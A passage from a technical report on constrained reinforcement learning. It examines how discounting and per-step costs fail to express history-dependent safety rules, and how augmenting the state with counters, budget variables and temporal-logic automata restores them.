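With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts $0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$ as much as one at step 0. An agent that behaved perfectly for 500 steps and then violated the constraint at every step forever would accumulate a discounted cost of

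$$\sum_{t=500}^{\infty} 0.99^t = \frac{0.99^{500}}{0.01} \approx 0.66,$$

which is less than the cost of a single violation at the start.

The designer therefore cannot reuse a budget from an undiscounted problem. If an agent spreads 25 violations evenly over 1,000 steps, their discounted total is about 2.5. A designer who discounted the cost but kept the budget at 25 would allow ten times as many evenly spread violations. An agent that delayed its violations could violate the constraint at every step from 138 onwards, 862 times in all, and still be within the budget.

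For the delivery vehicle, suppose each lap takes 100 steps and begins at the puddle. A fast pass has a discounted cost of 1 on the first lap, 0.37 on the second, 0.13 on the third, and about 0.0001 on the tenth. Driving fast on all ten laps costs a total of 1.58, so the designer's budget of four splashes would never restrict the vehicle. A resident who comes home during the last lap has almost no protection.

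Whether the agent gains by postponing violations also depends on how the reward is discounted. If reward and cost have the same discount factor, delaying a violation shrinks both by the same proportion, and the reward per unit of cost stays the same. If the discount factor is 0.999 for the reward and 0.99 for the cost, a violation at step 500 earns about 92 times as much reward per unit of cost as the same violation at step 0, so an agent that can choose when to break the rule will wait.

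Discounting a cost makes sense when the run might end at any step, because $\gamma$ can represent the probability that the run continues. It also makes sense for monetary costs, at an ordinary financial discount rate. Neither reason applies to a fixed shift of ten laps, where an undiscounted sum matches what the designer intends.

A discount can also set how far ahead the agent must look. Zhang and colleagues limit the future cost from every state to 0.1 in all six tasks. A violation certain to happen $k$ steps ahead has a discounted cost of $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this limit would rule out any certain violation up to 229 steps ahead; they describe their setting as a safe planning span of at least 100 steps. They report that methods of this kind are robust to the exact value. But the limit allows a 10% chance of a violation at the next step if no others follow, because its expected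 cost is also 0.1, and most people would want a smaller chance than that of a collision with another car.

### Staying within the written cost and still doing harm

An agent may satisfy the constraint only because the cost omits something that matters. The easier navigation tasks in Safety Gym contain one vase, and the easier pushing tasks contain one pillar, but hitting either adds no cost. Ray and colleagues did this deliberately, but an accidental omission would look the same in the results. A robot that never entered a hazard would incur zero cost, however often it struck the vase. The multiplier cannot correct this behavior because the measured cost never rises.

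The cost may also cover the right events while its average doesn't show how they cluster. Policy B, for example, had all its violations in one run in a hundred. Such clustering can be expected in practice because, as Li and colleagues explain, a robot that has just hit an obstacle is more likely to be in danger again soon. One violation therefore often leads to several more.

Researchers have proposed additions that address this clustering. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose measuring the longest unbroken series of unsafe steps in each run and averaging it over runs. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that uses the remaining budget and time to set a limit on the cost of each action, and enforces it while the agent is running.

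The reward can also cause harm, even when the cost is correct. *No More Hand-Tuning Rewards* (Van Havermaet, Khaluf and Simoens, 2021) gives a grid example in which an agent receives −1 for every step on its way to a goal, and some tiles may end the run in an unsafe state. The constraint allows an unsafe ending with probability up to 0.9, and three routes satisfy it. If an unsafe ending brings a reward of 0, the agent does best on the riskiest route, because failing early avoids further step penalties. If it brings −100, the agent takes a long detour with no risk, and if it brings −10, the agent takes the route the designer wanted.

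Van Havermaet and colleagues conclude that the designer has to know the best policy in advance to choose this reward, but their own figures suggest that the choice is a little easier. The expected returns they list imply failure probabilities of 87.5% for the riskiest route, 10% for the intended one and 0 for the detour, so any reward between about −1.1 and −41 would produce the intended route. The problem also comes partly from the budget. If the designer had allowed unsafe endings in at most half of all runs, the constraint would have ruled out the riskiest route and a reward of 0 would have worked. They propose leaving the rewards for unsafe endings out of the policy's objective, so that only the constraint governs safety. This seems right whenever the designer has a separate safety cost, since keeping those rewards would count the same event twice.

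### Are costs easier to specify than penalties?

Ray and colleagues prefer a budget partly because nobody can tell before training which penalty will meet a safety requirement. HASARD offers a test of that claim, because Tomilin and colleagues subtracted the cost from the reward with four weights and trained an agent with each. The table shows the average cost per episode in three of the tasks.

| Penalty weight | Neutral bystanders killed | Health lost in falls | Harmful items collected |
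|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41.34 | 408.35 | 50.49 |
| 0.5 | 33.23 | 399.14 | 23.06 |
| 1.0 | 24.60 | 2.29 | 6.03 |
| 2.0 | 8.55 | 1.20 | 0.03 |

A designer could not have predicted these outcomes from the weights. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 1.0 nearly eliminated the falls but reduced the killing of bystanders by only a quarter. At a weight of 2.0, the agent in the third task collected almost nothing harmful but earned no reward. A penalty can still work well, and in the easiest version of the cave task it produced the highest reward of any method that met the budget. But finding the right weight takes trial and error in every task. A method that adjusts its multiplier with a feedback controller avoids this search, and Tomilin and colleagues report that it consistently met the budgets.

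The budget therefore replaces one obscure number with a clearer one. Low and Kumar reply that designing a cost is no less challenging than designing a reward, but this concerns a different task, since someone still has to decide which events should have a cost and how large it should be. They add that this is especially hard when people are unsure what safe behaviour consists of. A budget does not help with these decisions. It is also unclear itself if the costs are obscure, because a limit of 5 on "creatures killed plus 0.04 times health lost" does not correspond to anything a person could observe and object to.

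How much easier a constraint is to specify thus depends on the harm. If the harm is one kind of event that everyone can recognise and count, such as a collision, the designer can assign a cost of 1 to each event, leave out the discount and set the budget as a frequency. Ray and colleagues' argument holds almost entirely in this case. With several harms, it holds if each has its own budget, and fails to the extent that the designer adds them together. When people disagree about what is unsafe, or can recognise it only by looking at a whole run, Low and Kumar are right, whether an engineer or a language model writes the cost.

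Low and Kumar's method supports this division. It learns from whole trajectories labelled safe or unsafe instead of using handwritten numerical costs, but it keeps a threshold for the proportion of trajectories that must be safe. The residents on the delivery route could probably agree on such a proportion.

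## Testing whether a per-step cost can express the constraint

For some constraints, no choice of per-step costs and budgets is right, so careful work on choosing them is wasted. The residents' rule against splashes on three successive laps is one such constraint, and a designer can prove this with a short calculation before training.

### Counting visits

Let $n_\tau(s,a)$ be the number of times that action $a$ occurs in state $s$ during a trajectory $\tau$. These numbers are the trajectory's visit counts. Without discounting, the total cost is

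$$C(\tau) = \sum_t c(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{s,a} n_\tau(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

The right-hand side contains the counts but not the order of the steps. Two trajectories with the same counts therefore have the same cost under every cost function, so any budget allows both or rejects both. If one is safe and the other is unsafe, no per-step cost can express the constraint.

In the ten-lap example, a vehicle that drives fast on laps 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 keeps the residents' rule, but one that drives fast on laps 1 to 5 breaks it. Both pass the puddle five times fast and five times slowly, and the rest of the route is the same. Their total costs are therefore equal, whatever cost the designer assigns to a fast pass, a slow pass or any other step.

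The exactly equal counts matter because they rule out silly costs as well as sensible ones. No budget on fast passes can allow the safe run FFSFFSFFSF and reject the unsafe run FFFSSSSSSS (F for fast, S for slow). But because their counts differ, a designer could separate them by assigning a cost of 1 to each slow pass and setting a budget of 5, since the safe run has three slow passes and the unsafe run has seven. This cost is silly because it would also reject a vehicle that always drives slowly.

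A per-step cost may be unable to express a constraint even when no safe trajectory has the same counts as an unsafe one. Suppose two safe trajectories together have the same counts as two unsafe ones. Each safe trajectory must cost at most $d$ and each unsafe one more than $d$, so the safe pair must cost at most $2d$ and the unsafe pair more than $2d$. But equal counts give equal costs, so no cost $c$ and budget $d$ meet both requirements. The same argument applies to weighted averages of any number of trajectories. Conversely, if the set of trajectories is finite and no weighted average of the safe counts equals a weighted average of the unsafe counts, a suitable cost and budget exist by the separating hyperplane theorem.

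A designer with a sample of labelled runs can leave the search to a linear program:

$$\max_{c,\,d,\,\varepsilon}\ \varepsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad
\begin{aligned}
&\textstyle\sum_{s,a} n_\tau(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le d && \text{for every safe } \tau,\\
&\textstyle\sum_{s,a} n_\tau(s,a)\,c(s,a) \ge d+\varepsilon && \text{for every unsafe } \tau,\\
&-1 \le c(s,a) \le 1.
\end{aligned}$$

If the largest possible $\varepsilon$ is 0, no cost and budget fit the labels. A single mistaken label can cause this, so it is worth checking the conflicting runs before giving up on a per-step cost. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, the solution fits the sample but may not fit further runs.

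### Discounting and lap-by-lap costs

With a discount, the order of the steps does affect the total, so the runs with equal counts no longer cost the same. Unfortunately, this doesn't help. Let $g$ be the discount over a whole lap, and let $a$ and $b$ be the costs of a fast and a slow pass. The total costs of two runs can then differ only through the term

$$(a-b)\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{fast laps}} g^{\,i-1}.$$

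The table gives this sum for three patterns. The last row corresponds to a discount factor of 0.99 per step and 100 steps per lap.

| Discount per lap | Fast on laps 1–5 (unsafe) | Fast on laps 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 (safe) | Fast on laps 6–10 (unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 4.10 | 3.43 | 2.42 |
| 0.366 | 1.57 | 1.15 | 0.01 |

The fast passes in the safe pattern come later than those on laps 1 to 5 and earlier than those on laps 6 to 10. So for any $g$ strictly between 0 and 1, if fast passes cost more than slow ones, driving fast on laps 6 to 10 has a lower total cost than the safe pattern. If slow passes cost more, driving fast on laps 1 to 5 has a lower total cost. If fast and slow passes cost the same, all three patterns have the same total cost. Any budget that allows the safe pattern therefore allows at least one of the unsafe ones.

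Discounting is only one way to charge differently on different laps. The designer could add the lap number to the recorded state and set a separate cost for a fast and a slow pass on each lap, twenty numbers in all. Now compare four runs:

- fast only on laps 1, 2 and 3 (unsafe)
- fast only on laps 4, 5 and 6 (unsafe)
- fast only on laps 1, 2, 4 and 5 (safe)
- fast only on laps 3 and 6 (safe)

On each of the first six laps, the safe pair and the unsafe pair each have one fast pass and one slow pass. All four runs are slow on the remaining laps. The two pairs therefore have the same total cost for every choice of the twenty numbers, so no budget can allow both safe runs and exclude both unsafe ones. Adding the lap number to the state doesn't let a per-step cost express this rule, which needs a different kind of memory.

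### Policies that visit the same states equally often

A CMDP usually limits an expected total, so the designer also needs a test for policies. The occupancy measure $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ of a policy is its expected visit count for each state and action, discounted if the cost is. The expected cost is

$$J_c(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a),$$

so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected cost, whatever the cost function.

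Such pairs are easy to find. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, proved that under mild conditions every policy that uses the history has a memoryless counterpart with the same occupancy measure. In each state, the counterpart chooses each action as often as the original policy does there on average:

$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \rho_\pi(s,a')}.$$

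They knew of no formal proof before theirs, but researchers on constrained problems had been using a version of the result for some time. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) cites several earlier sources for it, including a 1988 proof by Borkar.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate the construction with an agent that has one state and two actions, "continue" and "stop". The original policy continues exactly $n$ times and then stops, while its counterpart chooses at random at each step. With $n = 3$ and no discount, the counterpart continues with probability 3/4. Both policies continue three times on average, but the counterpart continues more than three times in about 32% of runs. If continuing a fourth time overheats a motor, only the original policy is safe, but any cost assigned to the two actions gives both policies the same expected total.

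The vehicle has the same problem:

| Policy | Expected fast passes | Runs that break the residents' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fast on laps 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 | 5 | 0% |
| Fast or slow by a fair coin on every lap | 5 | 51% |
| Fast on laps 1 to 5 | 5 | 100% |

A limit on the undiscounted expected cost either allows all three policies or rules them all out. The policy that drives fast twice and slows down once never breaks the rule, but its memoryless counterpart, which drives fast with probability 0.7, breaks it in 86% of runs. With a discount, a memoryless policy needs a slightly different probability of driving fast to match each policy's expected cost, but a matching probability always exists.

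Laroche and colleagues also prove that the counterpart can produce every trajectory that the original policy can, so if the original has some unsafe runs, the counterpart does too. But the counterpart can have unsafe runs even when the original has none, as with the alternating vehicle.

The designer can quickly rule out a limit on an expected per-step cost by checking whether memory would let the agent earn more without being less safe. In an ordinary CMDP, the reward and the cost both depend only on the occupancy measure, so the agent gains nothing by remembering what it did (although it may need a clock in runs of fixed length). When at most 5% of runs may break the residents' rule, memory raises the vehicle's return from about 2 to 7, so a per-step cost cannot express that constraint. Similarly, in Low and Kumar's experiments, a policy without a summary of the history could not fully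 comply with a history-dependent constraint.

A constraint can pass the test for trajectories but fail the one for policies. For example, "at most four splashes per run" can be written as a cost of 1 per splash with a budget of 4 for each run. But limiting how often runs exceed four splashes is not the same as limiting the expected number of splashes.

A per-step cost can sometimes express the constraint if the designer allows only memoryless policies. With one puddle, a memoryless vehicle meets the 5% limit if its probability of driving fast is no higher than a threshold just under 0.2. Limiting the expected number of fast passes to just under two allows exactly the same policies.

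This is a lucky case, and it no longer works if the lap has two puddles and the residents object to splashes at any three puddles in succession. Always driving fast at the first puddle and slowly at the second is safe, and so is the opposite. A policy that tosses a fair coin at every puddle has an occupancy measure halfway between those of the two safe policies, so its expected cost is also halfway between theirs. Any budget that allows both safe policies therefore also allows the coin-tossing policy, which breaks the rule in 79% of runs.

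### What Markov rewards can express

Most of the theory on this question is about rewards, and a cost is a reward with its sign reversed. A Markov reward, like a per-step cost, depends only on the current step. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways of describing a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. For each, they found a task that no Markov reward can express.

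One small example serves for all three. An agent visits two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and chooses action 1 or 2 in each. Its behaviour is acceptable if it chooses a different action in each state. The runs that choose 1 then 2, or 2 then 1, must therefore earn more than the runs that choose the same action twice. But

$$\begin{aligned}
&[R(s_0,1)+\gamma R(s_1,2)] + [R(s_0,2)+\gamma R(s_1,1)]\\
&\quad = [R(s_0,1)+\gamma R(s_1,1)] + [R(s_0,2)+\gamma R(s_1,2)],
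\end{aligned}$$

so the acceptable pair and the unacceptable pair earn the same in total. The four runs with lap-by-lap costs fail for the same reason. Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount or the transition probabilities does not help either.

They also checked whether such tasks are rare. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and used a linear program to look for a reward that expressed each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward. Rewards could express a smaller share of the sets when the acceptable policies differed more from one another, though they caution that this trend may depend on the environments they chose.

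For trajectories, the result applies unchanged to constraints, because a cost and budget that fit the labels rank every safe trajectory above every unsafe one, which is a ranking in the sense used by Abel and colleagues.

For policies, a budget is more flexible than the paper's standard definition, which requires all acceptable policies to be exactly equally good. A budget requires only that acceptable policies cost less than unacceptable ones, a weaker condition the paper calls the "range" version. In the two-state example, suppose the designer wants to allow every policy except the one that takes action 2 in both states. Charging 1 for each use of action 2, with a budget of 1, does this. The standard definition can't, because any reward that makes the three permitted policies equally good makes the forbidden one equally good too.

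However, their analysis covers only deterministic policies, and a CMDP often has a randomised solution. With two puddles, a budget of ten fast passes correctly classifies the four deterministic memoryless policies, because only the one that drives fast at both puddles exceeds it. But it also allows the coin-tossing policy that breaks the rule in 79% of runs, which a designer who tested only deterministic policies would miss.

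Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask whether a single reward can replace a constrained problem. They rank all policies that meet the constraint above those that violate it, ordering the first group by reward and the second by how close each policy comes to meeting the constraint. They prove that no Markov reward gives this ranking except in degenerate cases, for example when every policy meets the constraint.

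In the example of the single puddle with a budget of four expected splashes, the expected value of any single reward is linear in the probability of driving fast, so it cannot peak at 0.4, whatever weight the designer puts on splashes. A constraint therefore lets the designer express something that a reward cannot. But the constrained quantity is still a sum of per-step terms, so the constraint does not help the designer express the rule about successive laps.

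Skalse and Abate also prove that if two Markov rewards rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same way, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return must equal the other times a positive constant, plus a constant. No per-step cost on the same state can therefore produce the square, the exponential or the logarithm of another cost's total. A designer might want the square when harm grows faster than the number of violations, as it might with repeated exposure to exhaust.

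The exception is an environment shaped like a tree, where only one route leads to each state. There, the designer can transform the total in any way, because the whole history can be worked out from the final state. Skalse and Abate think this has little practical value, since the designer would have to know the environment in detail and the resulting reward would not work in another environment.

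Changing the formalism also has trade-offs. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective and argues that none is both the most expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. Linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "next", can state the rule about successive laps directly but cannot express some objectives that other formalisms can.

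### Markovian and non-Markovian side effects

The vehicle's splashes are a negative side effect, an undesired effect of the agent's actions that its model does not represent. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) defines such effects through a function $N(\zeta, E)$, the probability that the side effect occurs when the agent follows the trajectory $\zeta$ in the environment $E$. The side effect is Markovian if it appears immediately after the agent takes an action in a state, so that a single pair $(s,a)$ determines its probability. It is non-Markovian if it depends on a longer trajectory.

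A separate function gives the penalty, which also depends on the user's tolerance. This separation seems useful because residents of two streets could see the same splashes and disagree about how bad they were.

Saisubramanian and colleagues developed a method that learns a penalty for each state and action from feedback. They acknowledge that it cannot handle penalties that do not break down in this way, but some non-Markovian constraints do have a suitable per-step cost:

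| Constraint on a run | Can one step break it, whatever came before? | Per-step cost and budget |
|---|---|---|
| Never push a box over the rug | Yes | Cost 1 for each push over the rug, budget 0 |
| At most four splashes | No | Cost 1 per splash, budget 4 |
| Fast driving through puddles in at most a quarter of the steps | No | Cost 0.75 for each such step and −0.25 for every other step, budget 0 |
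| No splashes on three successive laps | No | None |

The constraint on a quarter of the steps comes from an example by Srivastava and colleagues, in which a vehicle causes a mild side effect if it drives fast through puddles for more than 25% of its trajectory. They correctly describe this constraint as non-Markovian, because no single step determines whether it is violated. Still, the costs in the table add up to more than 0 exactly when the vehicle exceeds 25%, so the designer could write the constraint by hand. A vehicle that must obey it in every run would need to keep track of the total so far. Srivastava and colleagues' method is more useful when nobody can state the rule, or when the order of the steps matters.

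### Three kinds of missing fact

The vehicle's history shows the number of fast passes in a row, but other missing facts are harder to recover. Let $H$ be the recorded history and $Z$ the missing fact.

| Relation to the history | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | $Z = f(H)$ | How many times in a row the vehicle has driven fast |
| Only estimable | $P(Z \mid H)$ varies with $H$ but leaves some doubt | Whether someone is standing by the puddle, if the vehicle records how often it has braked for pedestrians |
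| Unrelated | $P(Z \mid H) = P(Z)$ | Whether a leaking drain has contaminated the puddle today |

A constraint on trajectories fully solves the problem only when the missing fact is computable from the record. The record then contains everything needed to decide whether a run was safe, and a suitable memory can supply the fact to a per-step cost. Otherwise, two runs with identical records can differ in safety, and any constraint based on the record has to treat them alike. If the fact is estimable, the constraint can at least be stricter where harm is more likely. If the fact is unrelated to the record, the constraint can't make that adjustment, and the designer may need a new sensor.

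The same fact can move from one case to another when the designer changes what the agent records. In one task used by Saisubramanian and colleagues, a robot pushes a box and may dirty a rug. If the rug never moves and the robot records its own position, it can work out when it is on the rug. In one experiment, the agent had to learn about side effects using only whether it was pushing the box. In a driving task, the agent could use only its speed and had no information about puddles or pedestrians. The agents then had more trouble avoiding side effects, because they could receive contradictory feedback for what looked like the same situation.

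A designer can look for such contradictions by comparing the safety labels of runs with identical records. If careful judges who saw the street label these runs differently, the missing fact probably can't be computed from the record. If the judges saw only the record, different labels point to inconsistent judgement instead. With continuous states, exact repeats are rare, so the designer has to compare similar runs, which gives weaker evidence.

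### Is a richer state the answer?

Any constraint on computable facts is Markovian in a rich enough state, so if per-step costs can't express it, the fault lies with the designer's state description and not with the costs. The designer can make the state the entire history, assign a cost of 1 to the step where the history becomes unsafe, and set the budget to 0. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) similarly reports that a simple way of constructing the state can resolve a counterexample of the kind that Abel and colleagues found. Abel and colleagues deliberately kept the state fixed to learn what a designer can express without choosing it.

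Even a record of the entire history is not enough when the constraint depends on facts that cannot be computed from it. If no sensor detected the person by the puddle, making the constraint Markovian would require the state of the street, which the vehicle cannot observe.

Even when the full history would suffice, the number of possible histories is usually far too large. Ten laps with two choices each give only 1,024 possible runs, but a hundred such choices give about $10^{30}$. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the full history are a reasonable target for learning. Because no history can occur twice in the same run, the agent would rarely see the same one again and would need a way to recognise similar histories.

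Srivastava and colleagues add that expanding the state enough to make a side effect Markovian may make planning for the main task intractable. Low and Kumar prefer to keep safety in a separate model, so the designer doesn't have to change the underlying state whenever someone discovers a new unsafe pattern.

The designer therefore has to find a small addition to the state that lets a per-step cost express the constraint. Adding the lap number makes the vehicle's state space ten times larger, and a per-step cost still can't express the residents' rule. Adding a count of consecutive fast passes, capped at two, is enough and makes the state space only three times larger.

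## Adding memory to the state so that a per-step cost works again

The capped counter of fast passes is an example of state augmentation, which means adding memory variables to the recorded state so that a per-step cost can express the constraint. The designer decides what to remember, writes a rule for updating it, and attaches the cost to the augmented states.

### Building the counter

Two histories can share a memory value if every continuation leads to the same verdict after either one. Among histories that have not broken the residents' rule, one that ends in a slow pass is equivalent to an empty one, because breaking the rule would still take three more splashes in a row. These histories therefore fall into three groups, which end in zero, one or two fast passes in a row. A counter $m$ with the values 0, 1 and 2 separates them.

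At the puddle, the update rule is

$$m' = \begin{cases} \min(m+1,\,2) & \text{after a fast pass,}\\ 0 & \text{after a slow pass,}\end{cases}$$

and elsewhere on the route $m$ stays the same. Writing $u(m,s,a)$ for this rule, the combined process, or product, has states $(s,m)$ and transition probabilities

$$P(s',m' \mid s,m,a) = P(s' \mid s,a)\;\mathbf{1}[m' = u(m,s,a)].$$

The designer then assigns a cost of 1 to a fast pass when $m=2$, and 0 to everything else. Without the counter, the alternating run and the run with fast passes on laps 1 to 5 had the same visit counts. With it, they differ in every row:

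| Action at the puddle | Counter before the pass | Fast on laps 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | Fast on laps 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Fast | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fast | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Slow | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Slow | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Slow | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The total costs are 0 and 3. Since no cost is negative, the average can be 0 only if every run costs 0 (apart from runs with probability zero). An ordinary limit on the expected total cost, with a budget of 0, therefore enforces the residents' rule in every run.

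If the designer is willing to accept some bad runs, a budget of 0.05 would limit the average number of offending splashes, so the run with five successive splashes would count three times as much as a run with three. To limit the share of bad runs instead, the designer can add a fourth, permanent memory value, "rule already broken", and apply the cost only on entering it. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) uses a similar device, a flag that equals 1 only at the first violation. The flag's sum over a run is 1 if the run contains any violation and 0 otherwise, so its expected sum is the probability of a bad run.

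With a budget of 0.05, the vehicle's best return is 7.025 if every offending splash has a cost and 7.15 if only the first does. It gets 7.15 by driving fast on all ten laps in one run out of twenty.

### Remembering the remaining budget

Suppose the rule is instead "at most four splashes in every run". The natural quantity to remember is the number of splashes still allowed, which starts at 4 and falls by one with each splash. The vehicle can use all four and then drive slowly, earning 4 in every run. The coin-tossing policy with $p=0.4$ also earns 4 on average, but it exceeds four splashes in 37% of runs.

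Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, turned this idea into a general method for limiting the total cost of every run. In this report's notation, their memory variable $z$ follows

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d.$$

The division by $\gamma$ adjusts for discounting. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a budget of 4, a splash at the first step leaves 3, which becomes 3.33 at the next step because a splash then counts only 0.9. This keeps the update rule the same at every step, so the agent does not need to track the time step as well.

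The method then removes the constraint and gives the agent a large penalty at every step where $z$ is negative. Costs cannot be negative, so a run that exceeds its budget never gets back within it. Sootla and colleagues prove that if the penalty is infinite and the best policy still has a finite expected loss, that policy stays within the budget with probability 1. A practical learning algorithm needs a finite penalty, which only approximates the infinite one. In their tests, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high safety costs, but some reappeared at 10,000 or more, which they attribute to numerical problems.

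They added the variable to three standard learning algorithms and trained each to swing up a simulated pendulum. All 100 test runs from each of five training seeds stayed within the budget, while methods that limited the average cost had some runs that exceeded it. In Safety Gym, a few runs still went over the budget, and average task performance fell because the agent did badly in a few others, apparently by putting safety first.

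Because the budget is only the starting value of $z$, the designer can change it after training. Policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, though some runs exceeded the limit. Drawing the budget at random between 5 and 100 during training improved compliance.

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that when the running total of cost must stay within its limits at every step, an agent that sees only the current state and the cost so far can do as well as one that remembers the entire history. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) proves a similar result for a robust version of the problem, in which the transition probabilities are uncertain.

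If the agent knows what each action will cost, it can also enforce the budget directly. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) removes every action that would cost more than the remaining budget. This guarantees compliance as long as the agent always has a zero-cost action, such as driving slowly. It does not prevent harms such as collisions, which depend on what happens after the action. To address these, *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) identifies the pairs of state and remaining budget from which compliance is still possible. For example, a vehicle that is too close to the puddle to brake can stay within its budget only if the budget allows at least one more splash.

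A continuing task has no final total to limit, so a designer would usually limit the average cost per step. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) add the accumulated violation to the state. This total falls when the agent does better than required. The penalty for a further violation grows with the total up to a ceiling, much like a Lagrange multiplier that the agent can see. The combined reward stays fixed on the larger state space, whereas an ordinary multiplier changes it during training, so the agent's value estimates must keep adjusting. They prove that both the reward lost and the total violation grow roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, so the averages per step shrink towards zero.

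### From a formula to an automaton

Some rules are easier to write as a sentence than as an update rule. Linear temporal logic has a notation for such sentences, in which $\Box$ stands for "always" and $\bigcirc$ for "next". If $f$ means "this pass is fast", the residents' rule is

$$\varphi = \Box\,\neg(f \wedge \bigcirc f \wedge \bigcirc\bigcirc f).$$

In words, it is never the case that this pass, the next one and the one after that are all fast.

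The designer also has to connect $f$ to the model through a labelling function, which lists the propositions that are true at each point. *RLAF* (2025) gives the example of a navigation task where a state's label could be "goal" together with "carrying item". The labelling function is easy to get wrong. If the vehicle takes 100 steps per lap and the formula applies to every step, $f$ can never be true three times in a row, so even a vehicle that always drives fast satisfies the rule. The labelling function must therefore produce one label per pass.

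A finite automaton is a set of memory states with a rule for moving between them as labels arrive. To build one, the designer works out what the formula still requires after each label. A slow pass cannot start a forbidden sequence, so the requirement is still $\varphi$. After one fast pass, the next two must not both be fast, which adds $\neg(f \wedge \bigcirc f)$. After a second fast pass in a row, the next pass must not be fast, which adds $\neg f$. A third in a row makes the formula false, whatever happens later.

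| State | What the formula still requires | After a slow pass | After a fast pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ | $\varphi$ | $q_0$ | $q_1$ |
| $q_1$ | $\varphi \wedge \neg(f \wedge \bigcirc f)$ | $q_0$ | $q_2$ |
| $q_2$ | $\varphi \wedge \neg f$ | $q_0$ | $q_3$ |
| $q_3$ | false | $q_3$ | $q_3$ |

The first three states are the three values of the counter, and $q_3$ means the rule has already been broken. The designer combines the automaton with the vehicle's positions as before and assigns a cost of 1 to the move from $q_2$ to $q_3$. Software can do the translation. For example, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) used a library called SPOT in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*.

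The residents' rule has this simple form because it forbids an event, so a particular step can break it. Temporal logic can also require that something eventually happen, such as the vehicle returning to the depot. No finite run rules out a later return, so no step violates the requirement unless the designer sets a deadline. Deadlines and waiting times need timers, so *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning* (2026) adds clock readings to the automaton state. For "no two splashes within ten minutes", the memory could be the time since the last splash, capped at ten minutes, which has 601 possible values with one-second steps.

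The automaton can also help with rare violations, which give the agent little to learn from. *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives each automaton state a value $\Phi(q)$ that is higher when a violation is likely to follow soon, and adds a term proportional to $\gamma\Phi(q_t) - \Phi(q_{t-1})$ to the cost. Without discounting, if the values are 0, 0.25 and 0.5 for the vehicle's first three states, each of two fast passes adds 0.25 and a slow pass then subtracts 0.5. The agent gets an early warning, but a near miss adds no net cost once the vehicle has made a slow pass. In Safety Gym, this extra term improved the return at a given cost only when the penalty for violations was small.

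### Experiments with automata

Quint and colleagues compared PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, with and without the automaton state, in 12 Safety Gym environments. Adding the automaton state lowered the cost accumulated during training in 11 of them. They report that it did at least as well on both cost and return in six, which matches their figures for cost during training, but the count falls to four if cost is measured by violations at the end of training. The constraint in these environments concerned contact with hazards, which a per-step cost can already express, so the experiment tests whether memory speeds up learning, not whether it allows new constraints to be expressed.

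Their Atari experiments did include rules that depend on history, such as one against moving in the same direction four times in a row. In Breakout, violations of this rule fell from 13.6 to 0.45 per 100 steps, and the average score rose from 272 to 297. But the comparison agent seems to have been trained without a constraint, since its score is the same for all three rules tested in that game. The improvement may come from the penalty as much as from the memory.

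They also tried using the automaton as a filter that checks each action one step ahead and replaces it if it would break the rule. With the filter on, there were no violations, but an agent trained this way never needed to learn the rule itself. When tested without the filter in Space Invaders, it broke the direction rule 14.6 times per 100 steps, compared with 10.9 for the unconstrained agent.

Manganaris and colleagues tested three simulated robots on tasks that combined goals with safety rules, including one rule that stopped applying once the robot reached its first goal. Across nine combinations of robot and safety task, their method succeeded in 60% to 100% of runs, while two earlier automaton-based methods never exceeded 15%. They also trained a policy in simulation and ran it on a real robot arm in a storage cabinet.

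Their method predicts the lowest safety value that the agent will reach and avoids actions for which that value is negative, whereas a standard CMDP adds up costs. When they replaced this prediction with a discounted sum of costs, success on the safety tasks fell from 75.4% to 4.6%. A sum can express these rules on the product state, so the drop came from difficulty in learning. The comparison may exaggerate that difficulty, because the original version used a graded distance from violation and the replacement gave a positive cost only when a violation occurred. Success also required reaching the goals, and the agent's reward fell almost to zero, so the 4.6% doesn't measure how often the agent was safe.

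### Why the policy must see the memory

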